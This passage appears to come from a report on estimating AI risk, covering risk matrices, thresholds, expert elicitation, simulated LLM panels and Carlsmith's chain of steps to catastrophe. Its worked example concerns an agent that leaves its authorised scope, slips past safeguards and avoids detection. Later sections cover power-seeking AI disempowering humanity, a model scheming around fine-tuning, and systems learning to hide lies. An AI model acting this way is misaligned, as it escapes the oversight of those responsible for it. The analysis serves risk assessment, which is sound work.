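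The definition leaves room for judgement. A browser and an operating system are strong examples, but OpenAI relied on its own judgement to generalise from them to "many" critical systems. The company also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It cited, among other results, that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, but it did not say how small the remaining risk had to be.

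Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons led to a dispute about which evidence counts. Opus 5 did about as well on automated biology tests as Mythos 5, a more restricted model, but Anthropic considered Opus 5 weaker and found that it had not crossed the threshold. One reason was a 24-hour protein-design exercise in which Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 failed in both of its runs, delivering 17 unranked designs in one after giving up part of the goal.

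According to thezvi, this proves little, because a competent user would not have let the model waste hours. The objection has some force, since Anthropic defines the threshold by what a well-resourced team could achieve with the model's help, whereas the exercise tested the model working alone. It casts doubt on whether Opus 5 belongs below Mythos 5, but it does not show that either model had crossed the threshold.

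Capability thresholds can contain numbers. For AI research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it can attribute to AI. The number makes the finding easier to dispute than one based on "many" systems, but the finding is still about capability, not the probability of harm.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating in each cell. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes quantitative scales, which use numbers, from semi-quantitative scales, which use ranges such as 1–5%, and qualitative scales, which use words.

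Suppose the company calls a probability below 10% "unlikely" and one from 10% to 50% "possible", and calls a loss between $1 million and $10 million "moderate". It rates an unlikely moderate loss "low" and a possible moderate loss "medium". The company now compares two intrusions that the example agent might make.

| Intrusion into | Probability | Loss | Rating | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
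| A customer database | 9% | $9 million | Low | $810,000 |
| An outside test server | 11% | $1.1 million | Medium | $121,000 |

The matrix ranks the test server above the database, although the database's expected loss is almost seven times as large. This happens because each cell covers a wide range of expected losses, up to $1 million in the "low" cell and from $100,000 to $5 million in the "medium" cell. Where these ranges overlap, the matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. Narrower bands make such errors smaller but do not remove them. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can even do worse than chance when more probable risks tend to be less severe, as in this example.

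The rating also depends on how the company divides its risks. A 12% chance of a moderate loss is "medium", but if the company splits it into two routes to that loss, each with a 6% chance, both are "low". US rules for rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, including explosive debris and toxic release. As Koessler and colleagues recount, the regulator later replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is roughly the sum of the three earlier limits.

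If the company already has the probabilities and losses, it can multiply them and doesn't need a risk matrix. If it has only verbal ratings, the matrix is a convenient way to sort risks for discussion, but a poor basis for choosing between two risks in neighbouring cells.

### Arguments about numerical risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Many industries also have a middle zone, in which operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

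Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in such limits for AI. The limits apply directly to harm, while capabilities are only a proxy for it. They let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently by measuring both in deaths or money, though Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would allow this too. Setting a limit in advance also obliges the company to act on its estimate, and makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And because developers can choose how to stay below the limit, regulators don't have to prescribe safety measures that may soon be out of date.

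The main argument against threshold judgements is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. How much this matters depends on where the limit is set. The estimates for the example agent ran from about 4% to 20%, depending on how well the filter works. All of them exceed a 1% limit, so the company would know what to do despite the uncertainty. With a 5% limit, the decision would depend on the filter.

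Another objection is that a limit rewards low estimates. If the developers claim that the filter stops nine out of ten intrusions, the estimate is 4% and the agent passes, but if they claim three out of four, it is 11% and the agent fails. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and have different people estimate different steps towards the harm.

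Critics also point out that a general-purpose technology has countless effects, many of which its developer can neither foresee nor be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues accept this and answer that regulators would have to specify which effects count. Choosing the limit is even harder because it involves judging the value of human lives and how much caution is owed to future generations. Many regulators in other industries limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in 1 million per year, but their limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these choices, without stating them, whenever they release a system.

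They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates improve. Risk thresholds would mainly be used to set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. For the example agent, a limit of 1% per year corresponds to about one serious intrusion in 10 million tasks. The company could work out which capabilities, under which safeguards, would push the agent's rate above that.

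### What companies and lawmakers have adopted since

Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and may take the form of a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. Developers can meet this requirement without giving any numbers, since the Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact.

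The Code's approach to thresholds is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended. Signatories define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates to these definitions. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise relied on capability thresholds and verbal judgements in the 2026 decisions.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These numbers cover only severity, and the law sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as "foreseeable and material".

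## Structured expert estimation

The 11% estimate for the example agent depends on the developers' opinion that the network filter stops three out of four intrusions. Other experts might disagree, and experts' answers could depend on how they are asked. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. Engineers and scientists use it when they can't get those probabilities from counts or calculations. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes one of the largest efforts, in which several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities for a study of five American nuclear plants.

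### What a protocol adds to asking around

Suppose a manager at the company asks three colleagues whether the example agent is risky. One takes "risky" to cover any unauthorised login, another takes it to cover only stolen data, and the third has already heard what the manager believes. The manager can't tell how much their answers reflect what they know about the agent.

An elicitation protocol begins with a precise question. The example question specifies the event, the number of tasks and the period, but the experts also need to know whether the filter is on and whether outsiders may try to trick the agent. Everyone receives the same evidence and writes down a private estimate before hearing anyone else's. The experts share their reasons and revise their estimates, which the organiser then combines by a rule chosen in advance. Without such a rule, a company that received estimates of 1%,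 5% and 30% could pick whichever method gave the most convenient result.

### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts send their estimates and written reasons to a facilitator, who circulates a summary without names, including the reasons behind unusually high or low answers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the facilitator repeats the process until the estimates converge or a set number of rounds is complete. Because the experts don't know who said what, a senior expert's opinion carries no extra weight. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

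Convergence can be misleading, because an expert may move towards the group after hearing a good argument or only to avoid disagreeing with the others. If estimates of 1%, 5% and 30% for the example agent became 5%, 5% and 6%, the organiser would have to read the experts' written reasons to tell which had happened.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi procedure that does not aim for consensus. The experts study the evidence and make a private estimate, discuss their reasons as a group, guided by a moderator, and then make a second private estimate. The organiser combines the results mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share information. For example, the expert who said 30% might explain that the filter doesn't cover the server from which the example agent downloads software. If she is right, the others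 should raise their estimates, but if the developers can show that it does, she should lower hers.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give all experts equal weight. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which are test questions whose answers the organiser knows but the experts do not. For the example agent, the organiser might ask in how many of 1,000 logged test runs an earlier agent tried a leaked password.

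Experts answer each seed question with three numbers, chosen so that they see a 5% chance of the true value being below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With 20 seed questions, a perfect result would be 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four ranges.

Calleo (2026) sets out the scoring in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. If N is the number of seed questions, s the share of true values that fell in a range and p the share that should have fallen there, the organiser adds up over the four ranges

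T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p).

T is zero when the shares exactly match their expected values and grows as they move away from them. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The organiser reads this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could earn a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the information score is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the organiser sets a scale wide enough to hold all the experts' numbers and the true value, then adds up p × ln(p/r) over the ranges, where p is the probability assigned to a range and r is the fraction of the scale it covers. The information score is the average of these sums over the seed questions, and an expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information.

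The table compares two invented experts who answered 20 seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, every scale runs from 0 to 100 and each expert's three numbers are equally far apart on every question.

| | Cautious expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Three numbers on a typical question | 25, 50, 75 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in the four ranges | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.006 |
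| Information score | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.23 | 0.007 |
| Weight | 97% | 3% |

The overconfident expert is three times as informative as the cautious one, but her calibration score is a hundredth of the cautious expert's, so she has almost no influence on the weighted average. If the cautious expert puts the chance of a serious intrusion at 5% and the overconfident one at 30%, the weighted average is 5.7%. If their estimates are swapped, it is 29%. With equal weights it would be 17.5% in both cases.

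The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. The organiser tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

### Do performance weights work?

Testing experts is worthwhile because many do badly. Colson and Cooke (*Expert elicitation*, 2018) reviewed 33 applications of the model from 2006 to 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

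It is harder to establish whether the weights improve the result. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* examined the same 33 studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one, but this comparison used the same seed questions that had set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes earlier tests of the model for this reuse, and for judging the result by the product of calibration and information, which is also the formula for the weights.

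Cross-validation addresses the first objection by calculating the weights from some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. When researchers used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. It scored better because its forecasts were much more precise, even though they were less well calibrated. For the example agent, a company might prefer the wider but better calibrated forecast from equal weighting, since being wrongly confident that intrusions are rare could be harmful.

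Calleo identifies another weakness, which is that the calibration score assumes the answers to the seed questions are independent, although organisers often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. If AI systems improve unexpectedly fast one year, an expert who forecast ten test scores for that year may be wrong about all ten for the same reason. In Calleo's simulations with dependent questions, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies from the social sciences, he estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, but the result for any one expert depended on how he modelled the dependence.

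Hanea and Nane point out in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the model also requires a lot of preparation. For a new AI design, the hardest part is finding seed questions that test the right skill. An expert who can predict how often agents try leaked passwords may still misjudge how often an attempt becomes a serious intrusion.

### Three ways to combine 1%, 5% and 30%

Suppose that after discussing the example question, three experts still give probabilities of 1%, 5% and 30%, and the organiser has no reason to trust one more than another. The mean is 12% and the median is 5%.

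A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the three experts' odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 30/70. The cube root of their product is about 0.061, which corresponds to a probability of 0.061/1.061, or about 5.8%. On the company's rating scale, the risk is "moderate" under the arithmetic mean and "low" under the other two rules.

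The rules react differently when one expert takes a more extreme view.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5% | 5.8% |
| 1%, 5%, 90% | 32% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.001%, 5%, 30% | 11.7% | 5% | 0.6% |

The mean is appropriate if one of the experts probably understands the agent correctly and nobody knows which. Assigning each expert a one-third chance of being right gives 12%. The mean also preserves warnings, because it can never fall below a third of the highest estimate, but one careless high estimate can dominate it.

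The median protects against careless answers at either end, so it is a sensible choice when some experts may have misread the question. But a median of 5% stays the same whether the most worried expert says 30% or 90%, even if she is the only one who has noticed a real flaw.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, explains that researchers recommend the geometric mean of odds when the forecasters are well calibrated and their judgements are independent given the outcome. It is much more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to the difference between 0.001% and 1%. This sensitivity can be dangerous. In the last row of the table, one expert's extreme confidence cuts the result to about a tenth, and an estimate of exactly zero would make the combined probability zero, whatever the others believed. For the example agent, the arithmetic mean seems safer because all three experts have read the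 same test reports and none has a record of judging tiny probabilities. The company should also publish the three individual estimates.

### From benchmark scores to the risk of malware

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much a language model would help a criminal group create malware for an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without such help at 25%.

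The evidence came from Cybench, a set of 40 computer security puzzles. The organisers chose five, which had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make a private estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise.

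The organisers invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question. Two of the seven had misunderstood what they were estimating, so the organisers excluded them. The remaining experts thought that the models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The two groups disagreed about what the puzzles show. Members of one group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other group objected that writing working malware involves many connected problems, whereas each puzzle is a separate exercise. Lorenz and Fritz calculated that the groups' average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points. Murray and colleagues recognise that more puzzles would not settle this disagreement, and they recommend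 experiments that directly measure how much a model helps people with a realistic task.

The published estimates also show why it is hard to tell whether discussion helps. On the easiest puzzle, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30% after discussion, close to everyone else's. On the fourth, the estimates in one group rose from 40%, 55% and 60% to 55%, 60% and 60%. The experts may have learned from one another or may have conformed. Some participants also felt tempted to raise their answers with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

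The study is best read as a trial of the method. Estimates of this kind are also used in larger risk models. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a most likely value and a range for such models.

### When long discussion does not bring agreement

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether discussion helps with much larger questions. Specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) made forecasts alone and then in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for persuasive explanations. By the end, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%.

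The institute later arranged a longer exchange between people sceptical of this danger and people concerned about it. The sceptics' estimates started at about 0.1% and the concerned group's at about 25%, and neither group's had changed much after weeks of discussion.

No rule for combining estimates can resolve a disagreement of this size. The mean of 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.8%. If a government used either number, its decision would mostly reflect which rule it chose. The exchange was still useful, because it made it less likely that the two sides disagreed only through ignorance of each other's arguments.

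### How good are experts on AI?

Experts' forecasts of AI progress can be checked, and recent ones have often been too low. In the persuasion tournament, participants estimated when an AI system would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. According to the institute's later review, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%. In a 2026 report on AI research, the institute again found that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

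The experts' estimates of harm aren't necessarily too low by the same factor, because harm also depends on safeguards and on what people do with the systems, and experts could underestimate the safeguards too. But the record is a reason to be cautious about any estimate that assumes a system can't do something. If an expert puts the risk from the example agent at 1% because she thinks it can't break into a protected server, the company should test that assumption before relying on her figure.

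Rare events give experts little chance to learn from their mistakes. Suppose 20 companies each run an agent like the example agent for a year, and none makes a serious intrusion. If the agents' risks are independent, the chance of this result is 82% when the true risk is 1%, 36% when it is 5%, and less than 0.1% when it is 30%. The expert who said 30% would know that she had been wrong about agents of this kind. The other two would learn much less about which of them was closer.

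### Panels of simulated experts

Because human experts are expensive and few know both AI and the relevant kind of harm, some researchers have replaced them with language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully simulated panel of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each assigned one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability and then received a summary of the panel's answers before the next round. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed little between rounds.

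The team tested the panel on 100 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The questions were posted after the model's training data ended, and their outcomes were already known. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters. Its estimates were also less extreme, and cautious estimates can be well calibrated without being informative. With only 100 questions, chance could explain part of the difference.

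Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim in a safety case might be wrong. The safety case argued that an AI system could not give serious help to cybercriminals. The figures in the table are averages over ten runs.

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks grow faster than monitoring | 71% |
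| Serious attacks remain undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores hide real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a system down | 67% |
| Evaluators choose biased tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes to get around fine-tuning | 19% |

The standard deviation between runs was between 4 and 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues see this consistency as an advantage because other people can reproduce the estimates. But consistent estimates can still be wrong. Seven of the eight estimates lie between 62% and 73%, although the defeaters concern very different things. The defeaters might all be about equally likely, or the model might assign a probability of roughly two-thirds to any worry that sounds plausible. The team could test this by asking a new panel about the opposite statements. If the panel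 gave 69% to "serious attacks remain undisclosed" and 60% to its opposite, there would not be much reason to trust either estimate.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three models' forecasts with the outcomes of 568 Metaculus questions and found that all three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes". GPT-4o, a larger relative of the model in Barrett and colleagues' panel, overestimated by about 12 percentage points on average.

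### Newer models and better tests

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly, using five newer models. Each panel had five roles, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. In one set of tests, the panel predicted how well an AI agent had done on a cybersecurity benchmark from a description of the agent and the scores of other agents. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, whereas using the mean score of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, most of the panels' advantage disappeared.

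These are good results for estimating a missing score in a table of known systems. The example question is harder because nobody has written about the example agent yet and the answer depends on a rare event in an unfamiliar setting. The simulated experts also estimated their uncertainty poorly, since the ranges they called plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

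Lorenz and Fritz also repeated Murray and colleagues' malware study with simulated experts. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the more worried human group by 5 percentage points on average, much less than the two human groups differed from each other. That agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody knows which human group was right. Jackson and colleagues raise the same problem, and recommend putting simulated experts through a structured process like the one used for humans.

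A more convincing advantage is that researchers can cheaply repeat a simulated study after changing one thing. In a study of ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, the simulated panels estimated far lower ransoms than human experts did. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay about $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two numbers, although the question concerned only victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimate came within 6% of the human median. A company could similarly use a simulated panel to find ambiguous questions before asking human experts about the example agent.

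### Agreement among copies of one model

Agreement among fifty copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among fifty human experts, who have studied and worked in different places, because the copies have the same training whatever roles a researcher assigns to them. Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the roles matter. In the first round of the ransomware study, answers from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while answers from the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the copies had seen a summary of each other's answers, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

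Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. Spiro found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. For human forecasters he cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have equally large errors and every pair has correlation r, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging

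n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters would. With r at 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even 50 would be worth only 1.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event surprises good forecasters too, so the figure doesn't measure shared bias alone. Still, it leaves little room for errors to cancel out.

Douven's results support the same conclusion. He asked 15 models 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended. The mean of their answers had a Brier score of 0.313 (counting only the squared error for the event itself), worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. A statistical method that learned from earlier questions how to weight the models scored 0.241. It gave more weight to models whose errors differed from those of the others, but hardly any more to models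 that were accurate on their own.

Agreement within a simulated panel carries a little information. In Barrett and colleagues' test, the panel tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Lorenz and Fritz likewise found that the spread of answers shows roughly which questions are uncertain, but not how uncertain they are. If 50 copies of a model all put the example agent's risk at about 5%, the company has learned that the model's answer hardly depends on the assigned role. It should count the result as one opinion and weight it by how well that model has done on similar questions.

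## Breaking the risk into steps

An expert who puts the example agent's risk at 5% may not be able to say which part of the scenario she doubts. To identify that part, analysts often split an event into steps that must all happen, estimate the probability of each step separately, and multiply the probabilities.

### A chain for the example agent

Before the example agent can make a serious intrusion, a task has to arise in which leaving the authorised scope would help. The agent then has to attempt it, the safeguards have to fail to stop it, and the result has to be serious. Suppose an assessor gives these steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25. The answer for the year is

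0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.0135, or 1.35%.

Every figure after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of that step if all the earlier ones have happened. For four steps A, B, C and D, the rule is

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

This rule is exact and doesn't require the steps to be independent. Errors come from the inputs, and the third is especially easy to get wrong. Suppose the engineers arrived at 0.3 by scripting 100 simple break-out attempts, 30 of which got past the safeguards. The third input should instead measure how often the safeguards fail against an agent that has itself chosen to leave its scope. Such an agent may also be good at avoiding detection. If the right figure is 0.6, the answer doubles to 2.7%.

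The chain also counts only one attempt per year. An agent willing to leave its scope once may do so repeatedly in 100,000 tasks. If it makes ten attempts, each with an independent 7.5% chance (0.3 × 0.25) of becoming a serious intrusion, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.925^10, or 54%. The risk for the year is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.54, or 9.7%. Counting only one attempt could therefore explain most of the gap between the chain's 1.35% and the 11% from base rates.

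### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind in AI concerns a much larger event, an existential catastrophe, which permanently destroys humanity's prospects, for example through extinction. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems will cause such a catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power over people in ways nobody intended. In the third premise, an aligned system is one that does not seek power in this way. A group of superforecasters answered the same questions in 2023.

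| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power in ways that have a high impact | 65% | 25% |
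| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounded his result to 5%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their estimates for the individual premises. The superforecasters' two figures may still be consistent, because the table combines the group's answers separately for each premise, and the product of those combined answers can differ from the product of a typical member's own answers.

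The table shows that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the rest. The fifth premise, which depends on whether people would notice power-seeking systems and stop them in time, accounts for an eightfold difference by itself. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to make some visible attempts to gain power first, which would serve as warnings. But he doubts that warnings are enough, partly because penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people detect.

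In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Bates (2022), a health economist whose essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* builds on the same chain, found no published account of which inputs had changed. Doubling the fifth figure or slightly raising several figures would have been enough. Without the new inputs, the revised estimate is as hard to dispute as one that was never broken into steps.

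### Does a longer chain give a lower answer?

Yudkowsky has argued that multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to produce answers that are too low, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided the race for the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Donald Trump roughly even odds at each, and arrived at about a 2% chance that he would win.

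Several habits push such answers down. People don't condition enough on the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived four of them is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. People also hesitate to write figures such as 98% because they sound overconfident. Ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%, but ten at 98% multiply to 82%. A single chain also leaves out the other ways the event could happen.

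*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith's chain of steps towards catastrophe treats safety as the normal outcome. Eli would rather ask what it takes to reach a state in which such a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The AI researcher Nate Soares similarly lists things that all have to go right.

The framing can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the company behind the example agent says that the year will be safe only if the network filter works, the permissions are correct and the monitoring staff respond in time. If each step has a 90% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeed, the chance of a safe year is 73% and the risk is 27%. This calculation counts any one failure as leading to a serious intrusion, even if the agent never tries to leave its scope, so the 27% is too high. The 1.35% estimate is too low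 because it includes only one route to an intrusion.

In the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied to the worry about splitting an estimate into multiple stages. He argued that leaving an estimate whole has its own danger, because it can hide how many things would have to happen. He also added an appendix with fewer premises.

Bates's essay reports a small test of the objection, a survey in which 42 people estimated both the separate steps of a similar chain and the overall risk. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Splitting the question lowered the answer by about a fifth to a quarter. Yudkowsky predicts a drop, but this one is small compared with the hundredfold differences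 between people's estimates of the risk. The respondents may have adjusted their direct answers to fit the steps, so the true effect could be larger.

The objection is a good reason to distrust hastily chosen inputs, but not to avoid multiplying the probabilities. An assessor can guard against the problem by imagining, before estimating each step, that the earlier steps have already happened, and by comparing the product with a direct judgement of the overall risk.

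### Bates's distributions

A single figure for each step doesn't show how much people disagree about it, so Bates used the survey answers to include that disagreement. The survey's version of Carlsmith's chain assumed that someone eventually builds an AI with broadly human-level abilities. It dropped the 2070 deadline and excluded cases in which people order an AI to cause the catastrophe.

Bates picked one answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was about 1.6%. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher.

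Many results are low because a single low answer lowers the whole product, and no other answer can offset it, since a probability can't exceed 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change the result.

This shows that respondents' answers can be combined into many low-risk chains, but not that the probability of a catastrophe is 1.6%. Bates explained to readers that the average was a geometric mean of odds, the rule that turned 1%, 5% and 30% into 5.8% for the example agent. One reader objected with a case like this one. A game is equally likely to be one that players win 1% of the time or one that they win 49% of the time. A player who doesn't know which it is has a 25% chance of winning. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and anyone who used that figure would turn down good bets. For a decision that depends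 on the overall chance of a catastrophe, the right summary is the ordinary mean, which was about 9.6% in Bates's simulation.

Another objection is that randomly mixing assessors' answers can lower the risk estimate too much. Suppose one assessor gives each of the four steps in the example agent's chain 10%, and another gives each 90%. Their products are 0.01% and 66%, with a mean of 33%. If someone instead draws each step's probability at random from either assessor, the mean falls to 0.5^4, or 6.25%. More likely, the assessors disagree about one underlying matter, such as how determined the agent is, and one of them is broadly right. Mixing treats their disagreements about the four steps as unrelated.

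Bates checked this with the survey data. When each respondent's answers stayed together, the mean was about 17.3%, so mixing answers had reduced it by nearly half, to 9.6%. The rest of the fall, to 1.6%, came from using a different kind of average. Bates regarded an error of about half as tolerable on a subject where estimates differ by factors of ten, but acknowledged that the method works poorly when its inputs are related. The method also relies on the respondents being right about AI and on a chain of steps that covers only one AI system.

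The method came from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when rough calculations suggest the galaxy should contain many. It suits that puzzle because the probability that there are no other civilisations depends on the low end of the distribution. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilisations and none, the mean would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none. The method is less suited to estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, which depends on the mean.

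Bates's advice about research is more reliable than the headline figure. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance may believe that the risk is 10% whatever else turns out to be true, or that it is either close to zero or very high, and not know which. In the second case, finding out is very useful. According to the survey, the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take control.

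### The 2023 interactive model

In 2023 the project Modelling Transformative AI Risk turned Carlsmith's chain into an interactive computer model. Users can enter their own six probabilities or choose those of the specialists who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The median of the reviewers' results was 9.15%. The model gives no result for some reviewers because they were reluctant to accept how he divided the problem.

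The project also examined why Bates's uncertainty seemed to make the world safer. For two uncertain inputs x and y,

mean of x × y = mean of x × mean of y + covariance of x and y.

The covariance is positive if x and y tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. Greater uncertainty about independent inputs therefore leaves the mean of their product unchanged, as long as each input's mean stays the same, but it lowers the median. When the team kept Carlsmith's inputs as the middle values and steadily widened the spread around them, the median risk dropped from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed.

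The effect also reverses under a different framing, in which a catastrophe is certain unless people solve six problems. Spreading out the six probabilities then lowers the median chance of safety and so raises the median risk. The project concludes that being unsure about the inputs is not in itself a reason to think the risk smaller or larger, which seems right. It also says that it is unclear which framing fits AI better and suggests building both kinds of model.

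The model lets users combine the chain with broader comparisons, such as the record of past predictions of doom or the fate of species that met a more intelligent one. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested giving the chain and the comparisons equal weight. For the example agent, averaging the chain's 1.35% with the base-rate estimate of 11% would give about 6.2%. The procedure makes the weights explicit but includes no method for determining them.

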